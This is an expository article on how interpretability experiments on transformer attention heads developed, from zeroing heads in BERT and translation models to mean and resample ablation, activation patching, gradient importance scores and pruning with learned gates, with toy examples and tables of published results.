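# From Removing Attention Heads to Patching Activations: How Interpretability Experiments Changed

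## Attention heads and the ways to remove one

BERT, a Google model from 2018 that fills in masked words, and GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 that predicts the next word, are both neural networks of a kind called transformers. Nearly every large language model since has also been a transformer. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information from one word of a text to another. The base version of BERT has 144 heads, 12 in each of 12 layers. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how such networks arrive at their outputs, want to know what individual heads do. They usually study this by ablation, which means removing a head, running the network again and measuring what changed.

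To remove an attention head, researchers have to choose a vector to replace its output in the input to later layers. Between 2018 and 2020 they mostly used zeros. From 2020 on, studies of GPT-2 increasingly used the head's average output or its output on a different prompt. The choice can determine whether a head looks unimportant or vital.

### What a head reads and writes

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). It starts as a representation of the token alone. Each layer then adds its result, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the starting vector and the results of all earlier layers (leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation). After the last layer, GPT-2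 converts the stream at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

A head adds to this sum in three steps. It multiplies the stream *x<sub>j</sub>* at each position *j* by a matrix *W<sub>V</sub>*, which gives a value vector *v<sub>j</sub>*. For the position *i* that it writes to, it takes a weighted sum of the values:

*r<sub>i</sub>* = Σ<sub>j</sub> *A<sub>ij</sub>* *v<sub>j</sub>*

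The head then multiplies *r<sub>i</sub>* by a second matrix, *W<sub>O</sub>*, and adds the product, called the head output, to the stream. The weights *A<sub>ij</sub>*, called the attention pattern, sum to 1 for each *i*. The head computes them separately, by comparing a "query" vector at position *i* with a "key" vector at every *j*.

The attention pattern therefore determines where information comes from, while *W<sub>V</sub>* and *W<sub>O</sub>* determine what the head carries over and in what form it arrives. An experimenter can disturb the pattern without changing these matrices, or the reverse. The heads in a layer also work in parallel and their outputs are added together, so removing a single head is a well-defined operation.

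### Linguistic heads

In 2019, most of the interest was in attention patterns, because they are easy to plot and some closely resemble grammatical relations. A linguistic head is one whose pattern tracks a grammatical or semantic relation. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) searched for such heads by testing each of BERT's 144 heads as a parser, without further training. For each word, they took the other word that received the most attention as the head's prediction, and they scored these predictions against Wall Street Journal sentences labeled with grammatical relations.

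Head 8-10 (layer 8, head 10) links direct objects to their verbs. In "she bought the car", for example, most of the attention weight from "car" should fall on "bought". The head identified the right verb 86.8% of the time, compared with 40.0% for the best fixed-distance rule, which always chooses the word two places to the left.

Other results were less clear. No head did well on grammar as a whole. The best got 34.5% of all relations right, compared with 26.3% for always picking the next word. For nouns that modify other nouns, the best head scored 70.4% and the fixed-distance rule scored 70.2%, which is little evidence that the head specializes in that relation.

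The attention pattern alone is not enough to conclude that BERT uses head 8-10 to handle direct objects. A token contributes its weight times its transformed vector to the head's output, and that vector may be tiny. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes less (0.09) than a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 2 (0.2). Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured these products in BERT and found a large effect for the separator token, which BERT's input format places at the end of each text. More than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to that token, yet its contributions were small. Large weights tended to go with short vectors (a rank correlation of −0.69).

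Clark and colleagues had already suspected that a head can attend to the separator as a way of doing nothing. In head 8-10, words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator, seemingly because there is no direct object. The team's gradient measurements also suggested that, from layer 5 upwards, shifting attention towards or away from the separator would barely change BERT's output.

Even a head that moves a long vector from verb to object may have no effect on the model's output, because later layers may put no weight on that vector or another head may supply the same information. Clark and colleagues acknowledged this. They wanted to know what the model had learned, and they counted a syntactic head as a finding even if the model did not always use it on a later task. They also cited work from the same year by Jain and Wallace, who found that one can often change attention weights substantially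 without changing a model's predictions. Testing whether BERT uses head 8-10 requires an intervention.

### What to put in a head's place

The value that replaces an ablated activation is called the baseline. The main interventions differ in which baseline they use and in how much of the head's normal function they preserve.

| Intervention | What the experimenter does | What stays intact |
|---|---|---|
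| Zero ablation | Replaces the head output with zeros | Nothing of this head's contribution |
| Uniform-attention ablation | Gives every position equal attention weight | The values and the output matrix; the head goes on writing, but from a plain average of the values |
| Mean ablation | Replaces the head output with its average over a stated set of inputs | The part of the output that is the same on all those inputs |
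| Resample ablation | Replaces the head output with its value on another input, drawn at random or paired with the first | An output that the head really produces, at its ordinary size |
| Activation patching | Copies any activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another | Everything the patched activation does not feed into |
| Path patching | Does the same, but only along chosen connections between components | The original value, for every component off those connections |

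Zeroing a head's output is the easiest removal method to implement. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) multiplied each head's output by a mask variable, which they set to 0 to remove the head or 1 to keep it.

Making a head's attention uniform tests only whether it matters *where* the head reads from, while zeroing the head also tests whether it matters that the head writes anything. For example, Clark and colleagues found heads in BERT's lower layers that spread their attention so broadly that no single word gets more than about 10% of it. Making such a head's attention uniform should change its output rather little, but zeroing the head removes its whole contribution.

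The results of resampling depend heavily on the other input. A counterfactual prompt differs from the original only in the feature under study. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Copying activations from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model processes the landmark, while copying them from the Italian version shows where it processes the language. Neither experiment will reveal a component that processes something both prompts share, such as the fact that a place name comes next.

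Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, count counterfactual replacement as only a "partial" ablation because the new value, unlike a zero, a mean or a randomly drawn output, still depends on the original prompt and can carry useful information about it.

The terminology is inconsistent. Heimersheim and Nanda list "resample ablation", "interchange intervention", "causal tracing" and "causal mediation analysis" as other names for activation patching, but "causal tracing" also has a narrower meaning that involves adding random noise to the input. Checking what a study copied, and from where, is safer than relying on its label.

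### Why zero is not a neutral value

Zeroing a head replaces its output with a different one, often one that is unusual for that head. Training adjusts the later layers to the sums that occur in the residual stream. If a head writes roughly the same large vector on every input, the later layers come to depend on that vector as a constant. Zeroing the head removes the constant along with any information the head carried about the prompt. The stream may then hold an off-distribution activation, an internal state that the model does not reach on ordinary inputs, and training did not determine what the model should do there.

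Li and Janson divide the possible damage into two kinds. *Deletion* is the loss of information that the original value carried about the prompt, which is usually what researchers want to measure. *Spoofing* is the insertion of wrong information. The replacement value makes the model treat the prompt like a different prompt, or conflicts with the remaining components in a way that never occurred in training.

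A toy case shows how far the two can diverge. Suppose that all that matters about a head's output is one number, *a*. The head writes *a* = 6 on the prompt under study, 4 on a counterfactual prompt and 5 on average. The outcome is the logit difference, the model's score for the correct next token minus its score for a chosen wrong one, and suppose it equals

(*a* − 5) + 0.5.

Other components supply the 0.5. The −5 arises because the later layers have adapted to a head that writes about 5 regardless of the prompt. With the head intact, the logit difference is 1.5, so the model prefers the correct token.

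| Baseline | Value of *a* | Logit difference | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (head intact) | 6 | 1.5 | – |
| Zero | 0 | −4.5 | 6 |
| Mean | 5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Counterfactual prompt | 4 | −0.5 | 2 |

Removing the same head on the same prompt has an effect of 6, 1 or 2 points, depending on whether its output is replaced with zero, its mean or its value on the counterfactual prompt. Using the mean removes the 1 point that the head contributed about this particular prompt, and the model still gets the answer right. Using the counterfactual value removes that point and adds equally strong evidence for the wrong token, so the answer flips. Zeroing also flips the answer, but 5 of its 6 points come from removing a constant that is unrelated to the difference between the two prompts.

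The problem is worse if the counterfactual prompt swaps which of the two tokens is correct. On that prompt the intact model, with *a* = 4, favours the correct token by 0.5, and zeroing the head raises this margin to 4.5. An experimenter would therefore call the head essential after testing only the first prompt, but harmful after testing only the second.

The other baselines also have weaknesses. A mean depends on the inputs used to compute it. If nine in ten of them made the head write 6 and the rest 4, the mean would be 5.8 and the measured effect 0.2. Random resampling from an even mix would leave *a* at 6 half the time and set it to 4 the other half, for an average effect of 1. Mean ablation gives the same result for that mix, but only because the toy formula is linear.

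In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) put all these baselines on a single scale, where +1 is the original value, −1 is the counterfactual value and 0 is the midpoint. In the toy case, the position on the scale is *a* − 5, so mean ablation is at 0 and zero ablation is at −5, far outside the range between the two real prompts. In four language models judging true and false statements, they found that the contributions of many later components changed almost linearly between −1 and +1 and levelled off past −1. If a real zero ablation landed as far out as −5, its effect would therefore be hard to predict from the head's behaviour on ordinary prompts.

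The older practice has two points in its favour. BERT was trained with attention dropout, which sets some attention weights to zero at random, so its training already included partly silenced heads, though dropping a few weights is much milder than deleting a head. The alternatives can also go off-distribution. In the toy case, replacing the head's output with the mean of 5 would do so if the head only ever wrote 4s and 6s. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) credits Chan and colleagues with the argument that zeros and means both take a model too far from activations it could really have, and that values from other inputs are therefore better.

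Resampled values are not entirely safe either, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius *r* around the origin, with one activation at (*r*, 0) and another at (0, *r*). Copying the first coordinate of the first activation into the second gives (*r*, *r*), which is about 1.41*r* from the origin and so outside the disc. Each coordinate occurs naturally, but the model never produces the two together. Resampling one head while the other heads keep their outputs from the original prompt can create the same kind of mismatch.

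Whether the deviation matters depends on the claim. If the later weights cancel it, it doesn't undermine claims about the output. But it might activate a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs, so an experiment can seem to confirm a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. Grant and colleagues built synthetic examples of this, which prove that it can happen but don't show how often it does in language models.

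### Breaking a good run and restoring a bad one

Patching can also run in two directions between a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, on which it doesn't. *Noising* copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean one and checks whether the behaviour breaks, which tests whether the activation is necessary. *Denoising* copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted one and checks whether the behaviour comes back, which tests whether the activation is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two methods are not symmetric.

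In their example, components A and B feed a third component, C, and only C affects the output. A and B are both on for the clean prompt and both off for the corrupted prompt.

| | Noising A (B stays on) | Denoising A (B stays off) |
|---|---|---|
| C = A OR B | C stays on: A missed | C comes on: A found |
| C = A AND B | C goes off: A found | C stays off: A missed |

The same is true of B. Noising therefore identifies both inputs to an AND but neither input to an OR, while denoising identifies both inputs to an OR but neither input to an AND. C is the only component that both methods identify in both cases.

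Denoising can also miss early components that the model needs, because a late component's activation from the clean run already reflects clean input from everything before it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. Restoring only the neuron is enough to bring back "Prize", so the early head looks unnecessary, but noising shows that the model needs it.

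In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) add the case where C is the sum of A and B. Noising and denoising each reveal both components in this case. They propose running both and comparing the results. A connection that appears only under noising belongs to an AND, one that appears only under denoising belongs to an OR, and one that appears under both belongs to a sum.

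Most methods that search for circuits, the sets of components that carry out a behaviour, rely on noising. When two components, A and B, form an OR, meaning either one is enough for the behaviour, some of these methods recover one of them by accident. If removing A changes nothing, the method leaves A out permanently, which makes B necessary, so B passes the next test. The circuit therefore includes whichever of the two was tested second.

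Zero and mean ablation are also forms of noising, since both start with a run that works and disrupt part of it. So when researchers removed one head from BERT in 2019 and the score barely changed, the head may have been doing nothing, or it may have been one of two components, either of which was enough on its own.

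## Zeroing heads one at a time in translation models and BERT

Michel and colleagues zeroed heads in two trained models and measured how well each model still did its task. They did not retrain either model, so everything except the zeroed heads stayed the same.

The first model translates English into French. Its encoder reads the English sentence and its decoder writes the French one. The model has three kinds of attention. Encoder self-attention moves information between the English words, decoder self-attention moves it between the French words written so far, and encoder-decoder attention moves it from the English words to the French ones. Each kind has 16 heads in each of 6 layers, which makes 96 heads per kind and 288 in total. The team measured translation quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation. The intact model scored 36.05.

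The second model is the base version of BERT, fine-tuned (trained further) on MultiNLI. It reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and is scored on accuracy.

A small change in either score could come from the particular examples in the test set, so the team tested whether each change was significant at *p* < 0.01. For the translation model they used a paired bootstrap, which redraws the test sentences at random 1,000 times and counts how often one version of the model beats the other. For BERT they used a t-test.

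### Removing one head

Removing a single head usually made little difference in either model. Only 8 of the translation model's 96 encoder self-attention heads changed BLEU significantly when removed, and 4 of those removals raised it. The changes ranged from a drop of 0.53 BLEU to a gain of 0.24. With 96 tests at the 1% level, about one would be significant by chance even if no head mattered.

If zeroing a head doesn't change BLEU, then with the other heads in place the model probably needs neither the head's information nor any constant it supplies, unless the effects of losing the two happened to cancel. The significant results are harder to interpret, because a loss of 0.53 BLEU could come from losing either the information or the constant.

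Michel and colleagues concluded that most heads are "redundant given the rest of the model". The qualifier is easy to overlook. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026), for example, cites them for the finding that many heads are redundant and that pruning them does little harm. But removing one head changes the rest of the model, so another head that was redundant before may no longer be.

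The team also checked whether the same heads matter on other text by repeating the single removals on a noisier English-French test set and on a MultiNLI set drawn from different kinds of writing. For both models, the effects of removing a head on the two datasets had a correlation above 0.5, and the heads with the largest effects on one tended to have the same effect on the other. They called the most important heads "universally" important. That is a strong word for this evidence, since a correlation of 0.5 leaves three quarters of the variation unexplained, and each comparison used a single trained model.

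### Leaving one head in a layer

Next, the team removed every head in a layer except one and reported the score for the head that worked best alone. In BERT, this lowered accuracy by at most 0.96 percentage points, and no layer's loss was significant. Most layers of the translation model could also be reduced to one head with little loss, but doing this to the last encoder-decoder layer lowered the model's score by 13.56 BLEU, more than a third of its total. The loss was 1.55 BLEU for the encoder-decoder layer before it and 1.31 for the first encoder layer.

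Choosing the best head to keep on the same sentences used for the final score inflates the results. When the team chose the head on one dataset and tested it on another, all 12 BERT layers still showed no significant change, but this held for only half of the translation model's 18 layers. The drop in score for the last encoder-decoder layer grew to 18.89.

The decoder gets information about the English sentence only through encoder-decoder attention, which may be why removing heads from this kind of attention does so much damage. That doesn't explain why the damage is so much worse in the last of the six layers than in the others.

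The published figures also show whether the effects of removing single heads are additive. If they were, removing 15 heads from a layer would change BLEU by the sum of their individual effects. The table compares that sum with the actual change for each encoder layer. The sum excludes the remaining head, which is the one that looked most valuable when removed alone.

| Encoder layer | Sum of 15 single effects (BLEU) | Effect of removing 15 heads together (BLEU) |
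|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.13 | −1.31 |
| 2 | +1.12 | −0.16 |
| 3 | +0.98 | +0.12 |
| 4 | +0.65 | −0.15 |
| 5 | +0.49 | +0.02 |
| 6 | +0.55 | −0.36 |

The sums are rough, because most of the single effects are too small to distinguish from noise. Still, in all six layers, zeroing 15 heads together does more damage than the sum of their single effects. This is probably partly because some heads are redundant, so the model can lose any one of them but not all. Zeroing 15 heads at once may also push the residual stream much further from its usual values than zeroing one does. Later studies of GPT-2 found a related effect, self-repair, in which some heads change their output when an earlier one is missing.

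A single removal therefore measures only what a head adds when all the others are present.

### Removing heads across the whole model

To test removal across layers, Michel and colleagues ranked all the heads in a model by estimated importance and removed them 10% at a time, starting with the least important. They could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's before performance suffered noticeably, and removing more made it fall sharply. Both figures come to about 58 heads, because the translation model has twice as many as BERT. BERT's limit also varied with the task, from about 50% for judging whether sentences are grammatical and recognizing paraphrases to about 60% for classifying the sentiment of film reviews.

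Performance fell faster when the team removed heads in the order given by their individual effects than when it used the estimate. This fits the table above, since a ranking based on single removals puts a head near the bottom whenever another head can compensate for its loss, and may put that other head near the bottom too.

Encoder-decoder heads were again the most sensitive. Removing more than 60% of them ruined the translations, but the model still scored around 30 BLEU when only 20% of either its encoder or its decoder self-attention heads remained.

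The gap between important and unimportant heads develops during training. The team trained a smaller German-English model and repeated the removals after each pass through the data. After the first and second passes, BLEU fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, so most heads mattered about equally. From the tenth pass on, the team could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85–90% of the BLEU score.

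### Estimating the effect of zeroing from gradients

The importance estimate comes from the mask variable *ξ<sub>h</sub>* (1 to keep the head, 0 to remove it), which multiplies the output *a<sub>h</sub>* of head *h*. Let *L* be the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. The gradient of *L* with respect to *ξ<sub>h</sub>* says how fast the loss changes as the mask moves away from 1. Following that slope in a straight line all the way to 0 gives

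*L*(*ξ<sub>h</sub>* = 0) ≈ *L*(*ξ<sub>h</sub>* = 1) − ∂*L*/∂*ξ<sub>h</sub>*

Since *ξ<sub>h</sub>* only scales the head's output, the chain rule gives

∂*L*/∂*ξ<sub>h</sub>* = *a<sub>h</sub>* · ∂*L*/∂*a<sub>h</sub>*

The size of the estimated change is therefore the size of this dot product. Averaging it over inputs *x* gives the importance score:

*I<sub>h</sub>* = E<sub>x</sub> | *a<sub>h</sub>*(*x*) · ∂*L*(*x*)/∂*a<sub>h</sub>*(*x*) |

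A forward and a backward pass over the data give the scores for all heads at once. Measuring the effect of zeroing each head directly takes a separate evaluation per head, or 288 for the translation model.

The score uses the same baseline as zero ablation. In the toy case from the previous section, the head writes 6 and the logit difference rises by 1 for each unit it writes. Using the logit difference in place of the loss, the estimate is 6 × 1 = 6, which is exactly the effect of zeroing the head and six times the effect of replacing its output with the mean. For any other baseline *b*, the same derivation gives (*a<sub>h</sub>* − *b*) · ∂*L*/∂*a<sub>h</sub>*, a form that later methods for finding circuits use.

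Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, had already derived an equivalent score for image networks. They used the absolute value because training drives the average gradient towards zero, so a signed average would be close to zero for every component. An older method, Optimal Brain Damage, drops the first-order term for this reason and uses the curvature of the loss instead. A survey, *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020), calls the first-order choice odd given that argument. Molchanov and colleagues had argued that the gradient term still varies from one input to the next. If it follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation *σ*, its average absolute value is *σ*√(2/π), or about 0.8*σ*, and they found this a more useful guide to pruning in their experiments.

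Taking the absolute value also keeps increases and decreases in loss from canceling out in the score. Suppose zeroing a head raises the loss by 0.2 on half the inputs and lowers it by 0.2 on the other half. The average loss doesn't change, so the head looks irrelevant in a test of overall performance, but its importance score is 0.2 if the gradient estimates are accurate.

A straight-line estimate is inaccurate when the loss is curved. For example, suppose two heads each write 0.9 and the model's output is their sum, capped at 1. The sum is 1.8, so a small change to either head has no effect and both get a score of 0. Removing one lowers the output only to 0.9, but removing both lowers it to 0. Recomputing the scores between removals solves the problem here, because the second head scores 0.9 once the first is gone. Molchanov and colleagues pruned one component at a time, retraining and rescoring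 the network after each removal, to account for such dependencies.

Michel and colleagues also followed their advice to rescale the scores within each layer so that their squares sum to 1. If all 16 heads in a layer matter equally, each gets 0.25, regardless of the layer's overall importance. If one head dominates, the other 15 get scores near 0 and are among the first removed. The ranking therefore depends partly on how evenly importance is distributed among the heads in each layer.

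### Retraining after removal

In 2020, two groups asked whether the heads researchers can prune are the unimportant ones. Unlike Michel and colleagues, both retrained their models after removing heads.

In *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020) zeroed random subsets of heads in models that translated English into Russian or German. Each model had 144 heads, 48 for each of three kinds of attention. After zeroing the heads, they trained the model for another 30 passes through the data, and they averaged the results over three random subsets. Removing 60% of the heads lowered BLEU by at most 0.15. Removing 87%, which left one head per layer for each kind of attention, lowered it by 1.62 for Russian and 1.03 for German. Removing half of BERT's heads at random and retraining for 10 passes lowered accuracy by less than 1%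 on average over four tasks.

An earlier study, *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), used learned gates to decide which heads to remove and had found that heads in certain layers were more important. Budhraja and colleagues then compared keeping most of the heads in those layers of the English-Russian model with removing most of them. The intact model scored 29.09.

| Heads removed | BLEU, important layers mostly kept | BLEU, important layers mostly removed |
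|---|---|---|
| 25% | 29.62 | 29.43 |
| 40% | 29.17 | 29.57 |
| 50% | 29.01 | 29.35 |
| 60% | 28.99 | 28.78 |
| 75% | 28.48 | 28.35 |

Removing heads from the supposedly important layers gave the better score at 40% and 50%. But the differences are only 0.13 to 0.40 BLEU, and the standard deviation across random choices was about 0.19, so neither approach is clearly better. Several of the pruned models also scored higher than the intact one, perhaps partly because of the extra training.

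Retraining even seemed to make encoder-decoder attention less sensitive to pruning. In one configuration, Budhraja and colleagues removed 34 of the 48 encoder-decoder heads (71%), along with about a third of the other heads, and lost only 0.09 BLEU. Michel and colleagues had seen translation quality collapse when they removed a similar proportion, though in a larger model for a different language pair.

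In BERT, the location of the removed heads mattered somewhat. Removing all the heads from the top layers was no better or worse overall than removing them from the bottom layers, but removing them from the middle layers was worse in 14 of 16 comparisons. Retraining changed the surviving heads by similar amounts throughout the model, so no particular group of heads seemed to compensate for the removed ones.

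These experiments tested whether a head's location predicts how well a model recovers from losing it, but they didn't test the gradient score for individual heads. Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) tested that score in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*. They fine-tuned BERT on the nine tasks of GLUE, a standard collection of language tests, with five random starting points for each task. They also extended the score to BERT's MLPs, the other main component of each layer, which process each position separately. They then removed the lowest-scoring heads and MLPs for as long as the model kept at least 90% of its full performance.

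They called what remained the "good" subnetwork and compared it with two others of the same size. One was chosen at random, and the other, the "bad" subnetwork, consisted of the components that the pruning had removed plus enough randomly chosen ones to match the size. They tested each subnetwork directly after pruning, then reset it to BERT's original pretrained weights, fine-tuned it again and retested it. The table gives average accuracy on MultiNLI and on QNLI, a question-answering task.

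| Subnetwork | MultiNLI, pruned | MultiNLI, retrained | QNLI, pruned | QNLI, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Random | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Bad | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Full model | 0.84 | – | 0.92 | – |

Before retraining, the good subnetwork was clearly better than the bad one, so the score did identify components that the fine-tuned model was using. After retraining, the difference vanished on MultiNLI and shrank on QNLI. The good subnetworks mostly contained more than half of BERT, so a bad one of the same size had to include some of the same components, which makes the comparison less stark. But even the bad subnetworks had kept something useful from pretraining, since they averaged 0.67 over all nine tasks, compared with 0.52 for a randomly pruned BERT that started from random weights.

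Removing a head without retraining tests whether the trained model relies on it, while retraining afterward tests whether the remaining weights can learn to do without it. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) makes a similar distinction and adds that, if retraining changes the surviving heads a lot, they may no longer correspond to the original ones. Good recovery after retraining is therefore weak evidence that the removed head was idle beforehand. The test without retraining is more relevant for explaining how an existing model works, despite its problems with zeros and redundancy.

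Other results from Prasanna and colleagues give more reason to doubt that a head's score reveals its function. Which heads survived pruning depended heavily on the random starting point. Agreement between the five runs, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was only 0.15 to 0.32. Most heads had similarly low scores at any stage of pruning, so small differences could decide which ones were pruned. Michel and colleagues had found agreement between datasets for one fine-tuned model, but that doesn't guarantee agreement between models that differ only in their fine-tuning. The evidence is mixed, because *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) used a different importance score and found that the important heads in BERT were strongly correlated across datasets for similar tasks.

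A head's importance also depended on the MLPs. Prasanna and colleagues could keep the model above the 90% threshold with 22% of its heads when they pruned only heads, but they needed 49% when they pruned MLPs as well.

Finally, Prasanna and colleagues checked whether the heads that survived in all five runs were the linguistic ones. They sorted attention patterns into types, such as attention to the next word or to punctuation, and treated patterns that fit none of the simple types as possibly linguistic. The correlation between surviving every run and having such a pattern was 0.015, or 0.025 after weighting attention by the length of the vectors that the head reads. The test is crude, because an irregular pattern need not track grammar. It also can't rule out that BERT encodes linguistic information in combinations of components, a possibility they raised themselves.

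## Pruning heads with learned gates and further training

In BERT, the heads that survived pruning were hardly more likely than the others to have patterns that looked linguistic. By contrast, Voita, Talbot and colleagues had reported in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) that in translation models, heads with recognizable functions were the last to be pruned. They took this as confirmation that those heads matter most. But they kept training the model while they removed heads, so the remaining heads had changed somewhat by the end.

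Their models translate English into Russian, German or French. Each encoder has 48 self-attention heads, 8 in each of 6 layers. The team trained one model for each target language on WMT, a standard translation dataset, and another English-Russian model on OpenSubtitles, a collection of subtitles with much shorter sentences.

### Labelling heads by what they attend to

Voita and colleagues first ranked the heads in each layer with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method takes the model's score for its top choice of next token and divides it among the neurons of each earlier layer in proportion to their contributions. In every layer, a few heads contributed much more than the rest. The team then examined attention patterns, mostly those of high-ranking heads, and defined three types of head.

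A head is *positional* if its largest attention weight falls on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. In practice, that position was always the previous or next token.

A head is *syntactic* if its largest weight links two words in a given grammatical relation with an accuracy at least 10% higher than that of a rule that always picks the most common relative position for that relation. An automatic parser supplied the relations, so accuracy means agreement with the parser. The table gives some of the English-Russian results, in percent.

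| Relation | WMT: best head | WMT: position rule | Subtitles: best head | Subtitles: position rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb to its object | 78 | 41 | 61 | 46 |
| Verb to its subject | 45 | 35 | 77 | 45 |
| Adjective to its noun | 82 | 72 | 81 | 80 |
| Adverb to its verb | 52 | 46 | 42 | 33 |

The heads for objects clearly do more than track position. The two adverb heads in the table are borderline. Neither qualifies if "10% higher" means ten percentage points, but both do if it means a tenth more than the rule's score.

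The third type attends to *rare words*. In all four models, one head in the first layer ranked far above the rest of its layer, and it pointed to the least frequent tokens in the sentence. In the subtitle model, it picked the rarest token 66% of the time and one of the two rarest 83% of the time. These figures exclude sentences made up entirely of very common words.

All three labels describe where a head reads from and leave out what it writes. The team identified these types by studying heads that already ranked high, so it isn't surprising that high-ranking heads tend to fit them. Pruning gave the team another way to check the ranking.

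### How the gates work

Voita and colleagues multiplied the output of each head *i* by a gate *g<sub>i</sub>*, a number from 0 to 1 that is the same for every sentence. The gate works like the mask in Michel and colleagues' experiments, except that training sets its value.

Training will only close gates if the loss penalizes open ones. The natural penalty is the number of gates that are not exactly zero, called the L<sub>0</sub> norm. If the penalty were on the size of the gates instead, training could lower it without removing any heads, by shrinking a gate to 0.1 and making the head's output weights ten times larger. But the L<sub>0</sub> norm provides no useful gradient, because moving a gate from 0.6 to 0.5 doesn't change the count. Trying every subset of 48 heads is also impractical, since there are about 280 trillion of them.

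The team borrowed a solution from Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L<sub>0</sub> Regularization*, who had used it to prune the weights and neurons of other networks. Each gate becomes a random variable with a distribution called the Hard Concrete, and training adjusts the distribution. For every batch of training sentences, each gate gets a new value in four steps:

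1. Draw a number *u* at random between 0 and 1.
2. Compute *s* = sigmoid((log *u* − log(1 − *u*) + log *α*) / *β*), which also lies between 0 and 1. Training learns a separate *α* for each head, and a higher *α* makes high values of *s* more likely. A low *β* pushes *s* towards the two ends.
3. Stretch *s* to a slightly wider range, from *γ* (just below 0) to *ζ* (just above 1).
4. Set anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1.

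Louizos and colleagues illustrate this with *β* = 0.5, log *α* = 0 and a range from −0.1 to 1.1. A draw of *u* = 0.3 gives *s* = 0.155, which stretches to 0.086, so the gate is nearly closed. A draw of *u* = 0.1 gives *s* = 0.012, which stretches to −0.085 and is clipped to 0. With these settings, about 23% of draws close the gate completely and another 23% open it completely.

The probability that a gate is not zero has a simple formula:

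P(*g<sub>i</sub>* ≠ 0) = sigmoid(log *α<sub>i</sub>* − *β* log(−*γ*/*ζ*))

In the illustration this is 0.77, and lowering log *α* to −3 brings it down to 0.14. Unlike the count of open gates, it changes smoothly, so training can reduce it step by step. Adding it up over all the heads gives the expected number of open gates, and the quantity that training minimizes becomes

*L* = *L*<sub>translation</sub> + *λ* Σ<sub>i</sub> P(*g<sub>i</sub>* ≠ 0)

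The constant *λ* is in effect the penalty for each open head. Closing a head for good removes that penalty, which is worthwhile if the translation loss rises by less than *λ* once the other weights have adjusted. The team varied *λ* to get models with different numbers of heads, but this controls the number only indirectly. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2021), in *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads*, found it hard to choose a *λ* that left a particular number of heads, and had to add or remove some afterwards to make their comparisons fair.

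Voita and colleagues added the gates to the encoder of a fully trained model, then continued training the encoder's weights together with the gates. They kept the decoder's weights fixed so that the decoder could not take over the functions of pruned encoder heads. Almost every gate ended up either open or closed, so they could set each one to 1 or 0 and treat the result as an ordinary transformer with fewer heads.

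Continued training also removes much of the problem with zeroing heads. In the toy case from the first section, zeroing a head does great damage because the later layers depend on it to write about 5. With gates, the head is missing from some training batches, so the encoder's weights can adjust until nothing depends on the 5. By the time the gate closes permanently, the encoder has often been trained with that head's output at zero. A head that supplies only a constant could therefore look vital under zero ablation and still be among the first that the gates remove.

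### What survived

The model translated almost as well after losing most of its encoder heads. On WMT, removing 38 of the 48 lowered the English-Russian score by only 0.15 BLEU. On the subtitles, removing all but 4 lowered the score by 0.25 BLEU. The encoder has six layers, so with four heads left, at least two layers had no attention and moved no information between words.

When the subtitle model had been pruned to 17 heads, it still had at least one head for every function the team had labelled. The team concluded that these functions "are indeed the most important".

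The team also ran the experiment with gates on all 144 heads, including the decoder's. Encoder self-attention heads were pruned first, while encoder-decoder heads were among the last. The encoder-decoder heads that remained tended to be in the decoder's higher layers, which fits the collapse in performance that Michel and colleagues saw when they cut the last encoder-decoder attention layer to a single head.

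Comparing the gates with random pruning tests whether other heads would have done as well as those the gates keep. Budhraja and colleagues removed the same numbers of heads at random from an English-Russian model of the same size, then retrained it. They tried three ways of dividing the remaining heads among the three kinds of attention, and the table uses the best of the three. It gives the change in BLEU from each study's own intact model, which scored 29.6 in the gate study and 29.09 in the random-pruning study. The middle column is for models that Voita's team trained from scratch with as many heads in each layer as the gates had left.

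| Heads kept (of 144) | Learned gates | Trained from scratch | Random choice, then retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | +0.02 | −0.13 | +0.04 |
| 58 | −0.24 | −0.65 | −0.31 |
| 36 | −0.54 | −1.04 | −1.05 |
| 26 | −0.70 | −1.19 | −1.26 |

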